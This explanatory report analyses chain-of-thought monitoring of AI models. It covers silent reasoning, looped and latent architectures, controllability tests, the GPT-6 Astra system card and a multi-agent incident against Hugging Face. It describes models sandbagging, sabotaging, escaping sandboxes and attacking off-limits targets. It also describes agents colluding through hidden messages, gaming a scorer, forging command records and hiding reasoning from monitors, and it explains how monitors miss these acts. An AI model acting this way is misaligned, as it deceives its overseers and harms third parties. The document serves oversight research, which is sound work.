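No-CoT capability matters because a developer's argument that CoT monitoring makes a model safe may depend on what the model can't do without a chain of thought. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, splits the argument into two claims. The first is that the model can't carry out a particular catastrophic act, such as copying itself out of the company's control, without using its chain of thought. The second is that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought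 for that purpose.

This argument can hold even if the chain of thought isn't fully faithful. The model can add irrelevant remarks or leave harmless work out of the text, as long as it can't do the dangerous work without writing it out. But if models become capable enough to do that work without a chain of thought, the argument fails, even with a perfect monitor of the text.

Schulz proposes giving the model the usual tests for dangerous abilities while preventing it from reasoning in writing. Such tests are hard to get right. If the developer blocks only the section reserved for reasoning, the model may reason in its answer instead, and the test will overstate what it can do without written reasoning. The test will understate this ability if the model has it but doesn't show it, perhaps because it is deliberately doing badly.

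Schulz cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce meaningless filler tokens before answering. Each extra token lets the network do more computation in parallel, although it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. A test that requires an immediate answer may therefore underestimate what a model could do if it produced harmless filler first.

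Outsiders also can't always switch a model's reasoning off. According to Barlark, draganover excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and marked a remaining model's answer wrong if the model had reasoned. This prevents written reasoning from inflating the scores, but it can understate how well a model does without it. For example, if a model reasons on 8% of the questions and would have got half of those right without written reasoning, its score falls by four percentage points.

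### How much computation fits between written words

Recurrent depth lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. How much more depends on how many times the text passes through the repeated layers. The table extends the earlier example of a 100-layer network given a problem that takes 1,000 strictly sequential steps, and assumes that the network repeats half of its layers.

| Passes through the repeated half | Most steps before the next token | Written results the problem requires |
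|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary transformer) | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 150 | 6 |
| 4 | 250 | 3 |
| 19 | 1,000 | 0 |

With two passes, the network has the same limit as an ordinary one with 150 layers. As far as this limit goes, a developer that would have added 50 layers without concern has no special reason to worry about looping 50 existing ones. With 19 passes, the model can finish the whole problem before it writes a word. The architecture then no longer requires it to write out its working, though it may still do so because of its training.

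The name of the architecture is little help in judging the risk, so developers would have to disclose the number of passes, or the resulting limit, for outsiders to judge it. Repeating layers adds depth without the memory that extra layers would need for their weights, but it still adds computation. In the illustration, 19 passes mean ten times the computation for every token, including the easy ones, unless the network can stop early. Writing nine short intermediate results would take about as much computation on this problem and add none on simpler ones, which gives developers a commercial reason to limit the number of passes.

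Engineers often call a network with recurrent depth a looped transformer. After reports that OpenAI's Astra was such a network, Raschka (2026) questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. The table suggests that the answer can be yes or no, depending on the number of passes.

Fully latent reasoning removes the limit. An ordinary transformer can use the internal numbers from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A latent reasoning model feeds the top layer's numbers directly back into the bottom layer, so it can continue its reasoning whatever word it wrote in between, or without writing one.

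One design of this kind is described by Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. Part of the network, the decoder, hands its final internal state on from each token to the next. If the decoder has L layers, the longest path through it after t tokens is

depth = t × L

With 100 layers, a model could perform 1,000 sequential steps over ten tokens and 10,000 over a hundred. The computation per token stays the same, so the developer avoids the increase that discourages heavy looping. The tokens could be readable and sensible without containing any of the intermediate results. Opaque serial depth is fixed for a network with a fixed number of loops, but here it would grow with the length of the text.

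Internal numbers can also carry far more information than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 80,000 bits. Networks don't use all of that capacity, but a model with such a channel has much less need to put its reasoning into words.

It is still unclear whether these designs will outperform written reasoning. Zhang's technical report states that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning have yet to be established. The designs have also been hard to train, because methods for teaching a model to reason in internal numbers have often needed worked examples of the intermediate steps.

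Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, found a way around this on small problems. They started a model on easy versions of a task and gradually made them harder, checking only the final answers. Models trained this way learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, to tell whether a path connects two points in a network, and to add long numbers. These models did at least as well as models whose internal reasoning had been trained on intermediate steps.

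These tasks are far simpler than anything a coding agent does, but the result is a bad sign for monitoring. When worked examples guide the internal steps, researchers at least know what each step was supposed to represent. Training on the answer alone removes that guide, so nothing ties the model's internal "thoughts" to concepts that people use.

Korbak recalls in a talk that a decade ago researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, so that people could supervise them only by their behaviour. It was lucky that models came to reason in readable text instead. Schulz is less pessimistic about losing that readability and would accept a latent design if someone could translate its internal reasoning into language. The translation would need its own tests, because it could be fluent but wrong, and there would be no original text to check it against.

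### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI's March 2026 study of CoT controllability had reassuring results. It covered 13 models, and frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The test, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks covering science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and tool use.

Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding. Scores rose slightly when OpenAI told models that they were being monitored. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones, such as a ban on spaces between words.

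OpenAI found that, in two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Models that reasoned for longer had less control. More reinforcement learning also reduced control. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it was trained to answer maths problems correctly.

This last finding was probably the most comforting, because developers were doing more and more reinforcement learning. If it had held generally, the training that made models stronger would also have made them worse at disguising their reasoning. But by November, Pachocki and the OpenAI team were reporting that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

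The two findings on reinforcement learning may not contradict each other, because so much depends on what the training rewards. A model trained only on maths isn't rewarded for following instructions about style, and may settle into a way of reasoning that is hard to change. Frontier models are also trained on many tasks that reward following instructions, and that skill could spread to the chain of thought. In that case, the mistake in March was to generalize from one small model trained on a narrow range of tasks.

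An experiment by METR (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned open models on examples in which the reasoning itself follows instructions, then tested them on CoT-Control, a separate set of tests that was not the source of the training instructions. The models' reasoning followed instructions meaningfully more often than before. Developers can also give a model a weaker form of this training unintentionally, by training it on another model's transcripts when some of those show reasoning that follows a requested format. This may partly explain why model-generated data can raise controllability.

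The finding about long reasoning has held up better. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that recent models did better than older ones when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked them to leave particular content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty keeping it out over tens of thousands of words.

A longer chain of thought gives some protection because a single slip is enough for detection. Suppose a model lets the forbidden content through once in every 10,000 words on average, with slips occurring at random. Its chance of writing 30,000 words without a slip is about 5%. If a later model slips once in every 100,000 words, that chance rises to about 74%, so a monitor that would almost certainly have caught the first model would probably miss the later one. OpenAI saw the slip rate change at least tenfold in one training run, though in the opposite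 direction. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on length for protection without retesting each model at the lengths its agents actually write.

OpenAI never treated low controllability as sufficient for safety, and it said it didn't know why the scores were low. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has reported the scores in system cards so that a rise could serve as an early warning. AISI's finding that newer models have more control over their chain of thought is such a warning.

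### The AI Security Institute's trend reports

OpenAI's experiments are mostly on its own models. AISI tests models from several developers before release, and has tried to find out whether oversight is getting harder across the industry.

It started from *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report covers audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, a review of published work, and the institute's own analysis. It describes how the foundations of oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

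In Taylor's personal view, oversight at the time was "Not great, not terrible". People could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad, often by reading its chain of thought or because the model admitted it. But Taylor thought researchers might be playing on "easy-mode", mainly because more capable models will be better at subversion, more aware of their situation, and working on tasks that are harder for people to follow.

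The institute then began tracking the relevant properties in its tests. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The clearest change was in silent reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that the best model could solve, without writing any working, competition maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. These figures can't be compared directly with draganover's 25-minute estimate, which came from a different test.

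In a simulated environment with weak barriers, a monitor that read only actions also missed noticeably more escapes by recent models than by earlier ones. It still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This is consistent with the working-memory argument, but the monitor didn't read any reasoning, so part of the explanation must be that complicated escapes leave more traces in the actions. Models also sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored.

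AISI ran at least some of these tests with safeguards off and excluded refusals from the escape figures. These results therefore show what models can do when they try, and the controllability results likewise come from models that were told what to omit. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

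Growing capability, which developers have in common, could explain why several developers' models became harder to monitor in the same year, but so could changes specific to each developer. Anthropic had accidentally let its graders read part of its models' reasoning, and OpenAI had reportedly changed its architecture. Tests of finished models can't separate these causes. Stronger evidence that capability itself is responsible comes from the link between perplexity and silent reasoning, which appears across many models.

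### When the alternative is a weaker model

If a developer finds that a length penalty has damaged monitorability, it can train without the penalty. It can't give up better prediction as easily, because that is the purpose of pretraining. According to Barlark's summary, draganover's note concludes that developers would probably have to stop improving perplexity to stop silent ability from growing, and that even then a new architecture could increase silent ability further. A developer that weighs monitorability would then have to decide whether to train or release a stronger model at all.

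The evaluation was designed for a much narrower question. Often, not all of the decline in monitorability is an unavoidable result of progress, though a developer would be tempted to treat it that way. Publishing the relationship that draganover asks for would let outsiders estimate how much of a decline comes with better prediction and how much needs another explanation.

Suppose the trend among earlier models predicts that a new model, given its perplexity, should manage 12-minute tasks without a chain of thought, but it manages 30-minute ones. The model's greater overall strength explains the first 12 minutes. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from something else, such as the architecture, later training or noise in the test, and the developer can investigate it with small matched models. The developer needs to fit the trend line to the earlier models alone, because including the new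 model would pull the line towards it and make it look more ordinary than it is. draganover raises this objection to OpenAI's fit, which includes Astra.

Where greater capability does make models harder to monitor, developers still have some choices, such as using a smaller model and letting it think for longer. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that this can make a model easier to monitor at a similar level of capability, though it takes more computation to run. It requires a smaller model that can reach the same level, so it is least available at the frontier, where the concern is greatest.

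Extra training might also improve monitorability. Bakker and Anwar tried their method on models with undamaged reasoning, as well as on the three they repaired. It improved monitors' predictions of unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answers. This is evidence against the idea that monitorability inevitably declines with scale. But the method changes what a model writes, and there is no reason to think it removes the ability to reason silently. It could restore helpful habits in a model that isn't trying to hide anything, but a model that was trying to could still reason silently.

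Developers could also depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has pointed to monitors that read a network's internal activations. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. If scrutability meant only a readable chain of thought, this principle would come close to banning stronger models, given the evidence on perplexity. If other kinds of monitoring count, developers have to show that these make up for what the chain of thought no longer reveals.

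Schulz's two claims suggest a way to decide when a fall in monitorability is acceptable. For each seriously dangerous act, a developer could test whether the model can carry it out without its chain of thought. If the model can't, a fall in the average monitorability score may be tolerable, provided monitors still catch the reasoning that the act requires. If it can, CoT monitoring no longer supports the safety case for that danger, whatever the average score, and the developer needs other evidence before release.

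## GPT-6 Astra: a decline measured before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported the same day that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important things to know about the launch. The system card gives details from ordinary tests, tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, and an outside evaluation by AISI.

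### Less written reasoning, and less in it

OpenAI first ran its standard monitorability tests without encouraging Astra to hide anything. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. They often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed.

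On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. This helps explain the decline, but the decline still affects people monitoring Astra because Astra usually writes less. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

Two tests showed a loss of monitorability even when Astra wrote at length. One covered destructive actions, and the other used health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to it.

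On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was getting round the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Deliberate or not, the wording makes the workaround just as hard for a monitor to spot, as with the harmless-sounding remark in the earlier leap-year example.

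Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. On two tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On a sabotage test, the monitor did better only because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily than Sol, and on two others the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Full-context monitors still did worse on Astra at most lengths. A monitor that can see the actions therefore gains less from also reading the reasoning with Astra than with Sol.

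OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both models, which keeps the comparison consistent, but Sol may be better at interpreting its own reasoning than Astra's. Repeating the tests with another company's model as the monitor would show whether this accounts for any of the gap.

### Control over the chain of thought

In March, OpenAI was reassured that models were bad at following instructions about their reasoning. Astra follows them much better. Because long chains of thought are harder to control, OpenAI compared models using chains of thought of similar length. AISI ran its own version of this test and also tested maths without written reasoning.

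| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction, in chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows the instruction (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths horizon without a chain of thought (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI saw the increase on all three question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction. The difference may be larger in ordinary use than in the first row, because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, which are easier to control.

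In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. This is good evidence that Astra can control what its chain of thought contains. But the question only required recalling a name, so the example is no evidence that Astra can work through a hard problem while writing unrelated text.

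### What happened when OpenAI pushed the model to evade

OpenAI next told Astra to misbehave in isolated test environments and, in most cases, to keep the misbehaviour hidden. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would misbehave without being told to.

| What Astra was told to do | CoT-only monitor | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems | Missed far more than with Sol | Missed almost nothing |
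| Break out of a restricted environment | Missed some, mostly when Astra reasoned little | Missed nothing |
| Attack an off-limits target | Missed some once Astra knew about the monitor | Missed nothing |
| Do badly on a test on purpose | Missed most or all | Missed most or all |

The second column of results is for monitors built to tolerate many false alarms, except in the last row, which is for the first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system. In the sabotage tests, the everyday system performed worse than the specially built monitor. Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team, so people might have noticed the sabotage later than necessary. OpenAI also published a case in which a full-context monitor processed the whole record of the sabotage and didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag.

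The result for the off-limits target is the most worrying in one respect, because Astra's attacks became harder to catch although nobody had asked it to hide anything. OpenAI had to order Astra to attack, because it rarely did so otherwise. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack when the researchers didn't mention a monitor, but substantially fewer when Astra knew that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning at all. Sol did not react this way to being monitored.

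The tendency seems to depend on the task, and nobody has worked out what triggers it. In the tests of deliberate underperformance, knowing about the monitor made little difference until OpenAI also told Astra to evade it.

OpenAI found no sign of hidden coded reasoning, in which a model conceals the working for one task inside innocent text about another. The researchers gave Astra maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on software. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor looking for unrelated maths always noticed.

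OpenAI infers from this that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this inference goes too far, because a model can write out the parts of a plan that look like normal work and leave only the incriminating part unwritten. The maths test couldn't have detected this, because any written maths was out of place in it. Most of the reasoning needed to sabotage a software company would be about software, so it wouldn't stand out.

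### Deliberate underperformance and the trouble with scores

The worst results came from sandbagging. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, both models deliberately did badly when told to, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's cases and fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a coding test, the monitor caught none of Astra's cases. Sol can't be compared on that test because it didn't sandbag even when instructed to.

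The everyday monitor, which could see Astra's answers as well as its reasoning, caught only 2.1% of the coding cases when Astra was trying to avoid detection. On the knowledge questions, it caught almost nothing from either model, even when OpenAI hadn't told them to avoid detection, so part of this weakness predates Astra. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks like ignorance, and a monitor that isn't checking for sandbagging is unlikely to flag it.

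OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Developers rely on capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that deliberately scored below a danger threshold could end up with weaker ones. But Mowshowitz points out that a sandbagging model also has to keep its results consistent across many tests. If it solved hard problems in one test and failed easier ones of the same kind in another, people could notice without reading its reasoning.

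OpenAI also tested whether Astra could manipulate its measured monitorability. On the impossible coding tasks, the CoT monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable than when it asked Astra to be more monitorable. Sol's results barely changed. Astra couldn't raise its score above its usual level when asked, which is odd because writing out more of its reasoning seems easy.

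That inability offers limited reassurance, because a model could mislead its developer just by writing as openly as usual during tests and less openly in real use. Its test score would then overstate how monitorable it is outside the tests. OpenAI showed that Astra has the control needed to do this, though only when instructed and on only one of OpenAI's tests.

The model would also have to recognize when it was being tested. In simulated staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in about half of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Monitorability scores are therefore less trustworthy for models that can control their chains of thought, as Astra can, than for models that can't. Comparisons between two versions of a model could also mislead, because a training choice that improved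 control might reduce monitorability in use without changing the test score.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In AISI's pre-release tests, Astra had a maths horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning that without writing any working it could solve about half of the competition problems that would take a strong student that long. This was more than eight times Sol's horizon of 3.6 minutes. According to 凤凰网, Astra was the model behind the 40-minute figure in AISI's December report.

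AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the September estimate. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, Astra may have reproduced memorized answers. Repeating the test with problems written after Astra's training would settle this, but the test requires turning reasoning off. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers that setting, so most outside researchers can't repeat the test.

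The institute could generally understand Astra's raw chains of thought, but they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some preliminary evidence suggested that the chains became harder to read in the later steps of long tasks.

A more practical problem was that, in long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries outsiders see in place of the raw reasoning were missing. If customers' summaries are missing at a similar rate, they may have almost nothing to monitor except actions, however informative Astra's real chain of thought is.

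AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had little time and did not complete any tests of Astra working as an agent. It also did not test whether Astra can evade a monitor, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Its results support OpenAI's findings on silent reasoning and control, but no one outside OpenAI did a comparable check of its evasion figures before release.

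### The report of recurrent depth

The public argument began before OpenAI published any of this. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used recurrent depth (repeated passes through a network's layers), citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. The Information wrote that the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking, but that this wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra.

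The first reactions were much more alarmed than the article. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that OpenAI was about to cross a safety redline. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, though Greenblatt noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited and mainly feared that developers would scale it up. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the news very bad if true.

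Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours, wanting to prevent what TNW quotes as "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He stated that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the earlier illustration, doubling the depth of a 100-layer network would let it do more computation without writing, but it would still need to write down four intermediate results for a 1,000-step problem, compared with nine before.

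Several critics then revised their views. Larsen called the clarification great news and the architecture less bad than expected, but said it was very important that companies go no further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried by a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, and thought the real danger was that this step would gradually lead to many more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged OpenAI to help set an industry standard.

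Astra's design reassured these critics, but the system card appeared the next day with evidence that Astra was less monitorable. A model can be close to GPT-4 in depth and still be much harder to monitor than Sol.

### Why monitorability fell

In the system card, OpenAI states that it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure acted on Astra's chain of thought. It is also quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning and is correlated with capability without a chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, went further and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

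The card's statement about architecture covers only controllability. Extra depth would be expected to affect mainly silent reasoning, where AISI measured the eightfold increase, and the statement does not rule out such an effect.

Pachocki's figure doesn't settle this either. The comparison is with GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Doubling a model's depth also doesn't mean it can silently solve problems that are twice as hard. Some problems may need only a few more steps than the old limit allowed.

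In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons. First, better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free from pressure.

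This last reason concerns how developers train models, and it resembles the indirect effect of output supervision discussed earlier. If it matters much, "capability gains" is an incomplete explanation, and developers may be able to do more about the problem than the phrase suggests.

Mowshowitz accepts that capability accounts for a large part of the decline but argues that the rest must have another cause. Given Astra's general ability, Mowshowitz would have expected a maths horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. AISI's estimate is 30.9 minutes, which is 3.4 to 6.2 times as long. The expected range is a personal judgement based on a short series of OpenAI models. Contamination could account for some of the excess, but it would take a lot to account for all of it.

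Mowshowitz also notes that the losses are greatest in tests where a model might have a reason to hide its thinking, such as those on destructive actions, sabotage and health. This could indicate learned concealment, but it also follows from the working-memory argument, since a model can often misbehave without much reasoning while a hard physics problem still requires it to write out its working. The pattern therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

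The change during reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning didn't seem to reduce monitorability at the scale it examined. In March, it reported that further training made chains of thought less controllable. Astra's chains of thought became more controllable as training went on. Greater intelligence might explain the reversal, but so might a change in the tasks, rewards or data. Mowshowitz suggests that the training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

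To separate the effect of the architecture from that of general capability, OpenAI could train pairs of smaller models with and without recurrent depth, at several sizes, and plot each model's silent reasoning ability against its perplexity. If both kinds fell on the same line, recurrent depth would improve silent reasoning only by making models better at prediction. If the models with recurrent depth were consistently above the line for those without it, the architecture would have an effect of its own. Comparing each pair at equal training compute would show the total effect of choosing the architecture, which a developer needs to know before adopting it.

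Explaining the rise in control requires a different experiment. OpenAI could repeat part of Astra's reinforcement learning from an early saved version, leaving out one suspected cause, such as the supervision of messages to other AI systems. If control rose just as much, OpenAI could rule out that cause.

The November study by Pachocki and an OpenAI team offers partial evidence about what caused Astra's decline. Its finding on perplexity supports the capability explanation, but its findings on architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data make it less likely that capability alone is responsible. How much each factor contributed is still unknown because the team's summary doesn't break down the decline by cause.

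OpenAI's simplest explanation would be the worst one for safety if it were right, because developers can drop a harmful reward more easily than they can give up capability.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's case for release is that Astra behaves better than Sol. It regards alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows what models are doing. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes a seesaw in which models may be getting safer but harder to monitor.

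Several tests support OpenAI's claim about behaviour:

| Behaviour at the highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during a hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 tasks taken from its staff's coding work. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned.

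These flags depend partly on the monitor's reading of the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about its misbehaviour might be flagged less often without behaving any better. Mowshowitz raises this objection to much of OpenAI's alignment evidence. It could explain the whole difference in the staff tasks only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misbehaviour was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. The monitor could also see the models' actions, so this seems unlikely for conspicuous misbehaviour such as deleting data, but it's more plausible for subtle deception.

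This objection applies less to the tests in the table, because they measure whether the model took a forbidden action. But a model may act differently when it knows it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs in a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo still declined to treat low rates like this as substantial evidence about alignment, because it had only three days for testing and Astra too often showed that it knew it was being tested.

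AISI's results suggest the opposite. In 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The system card included these figures, and on September 28 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) added that Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol or GPT-5.5.

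Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions. Even so, Astra was better aligned than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but not in this one, which concerns hacking, the field in which Astra is most dangerous.

OpenAI had another reason to think release was safe enough. Most of the failures involved monitors that read only the chain of thought, whereas its everyday monitoring system also reads actions. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. By late October, it had also put activation probes at the front of its internal system, so that system depends less on what models write. The argument is strong when the concern is conspicuous sabotage but weak when it is sandbagging, where seeing the actions didn't help.

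OpenAI also stressed that its worst findings came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the findings on evasion, but monitorability also fell in the standard tests, which included no such instructions.

At the end of the system card's discussion, OpenAI promises not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models stay aligned in situations they weren't trained for. It did not define the limit. A usable definition would have to specify which monitor and tests count, how far the monitor's performance may fall, and who decides. The exception may be sensible, but OpenAI hasn't specified what evidence would qualify.

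The omission matters because OpenAI expects that, if future generations of models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Which of the four requests OpenAI met

OpenAI scored the finished model, as requested. It tested Astra with several kinds of monitor, in ordinary and adversarial conditions, and let an outside institute run its own tests. It also met the request for publication, releasing the results on the same day as the model and in enough detail for critics to use its figures in their arguments. OpenAI disclosed that it probably couldn't catch Astra deliberately failing a test, which few companies would volunteer about their own product.

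OpenAI only partly met the request to measure the effects of particular decisions. It compared Astra with Sol and tracked controllability through training, but neither method isolates a cause. Its statements about grading and architecture rest on investigations that outsiders can't check. The November study came two months after customers got the model.

The decline did not block or visibly change the release. In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers weigh monitorability with other evidence, and OpenAI did so when it acknowledged the loss and gave its reasons for accepting it. OpenAI did not meet the stricter standard, under which a bad enough result must stop a release, because it had no published threshold for stopping one.

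## Whether preserving monitorability is worth its cost

OpenAI accepted a less monitorable model because it judged that Astra behaved better. Another developer might reasonably choose the opposite and pay more to run a model whose reasoning it can read. The right choice depends on how useful readable reasoning is in practice and what a developer has to give up to keep it.

### What investigators learned from the reasoning

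The Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of how useful monitorability is. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages and began working together to fool the scoring system. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

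OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought.

To find out why the agents attacked, the investigators had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, 89 wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents (many had several motives). Agents often wrote that the attack was off limits. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged this but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A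 search for agents that had considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which did.

The commands alone would have shown that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but not why. The same commands could have come from agents that mistook the attack for part of the test, or from agents that wanted the company's data for some purpose of their own. A developer would respond differently in each case. Clearer instructions might stop agents that had misunderstood the test, but most of these agents had not misunderstood it.

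The agents had also tampered with the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating, so they found a way to show one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. In one, the command shown should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST", which appeared immediately. The fakes that METR found were all small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

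The agents showed no such interest in altering their chains of thought, and a search of all the transcripts found no plans to do so. METR thinks they may have learned during training that graders don't read their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to keep it out of the reward. They may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If the first explanation is right, investigators had one record that the agents hadn't tried to fake because OpenAI had tried to keep reasoning out of the reward.

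Greenblatt wrote in September that the investigation had relied heavily on chains of thought, and that it would have been greatly undermined if the agents had reasoned in their networks' internal numbers. Agents that could plan at length without writing might also have used fake commands to build up an elaborate false account of what they were doing. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered even half of what they did. The kinds of evidence they used suggest which half would have been at risk:

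| Question | Main evidence | Without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When and how did the agents attack? | Messages, commands | Mostly answerable |
| Why did they join? | Reasoning, some messages | Largely guesswork |
| Did they know it was off limits? | Reasoning | Largely guesswork |
| Did they consider telling a human? | Reasoning | Only that they told nobody |
| Were the recorded commands real? | Commands, odd outputs, reasoning | Harder to establish |

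Reading the reasoning was expensive and not fully reliable. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators.

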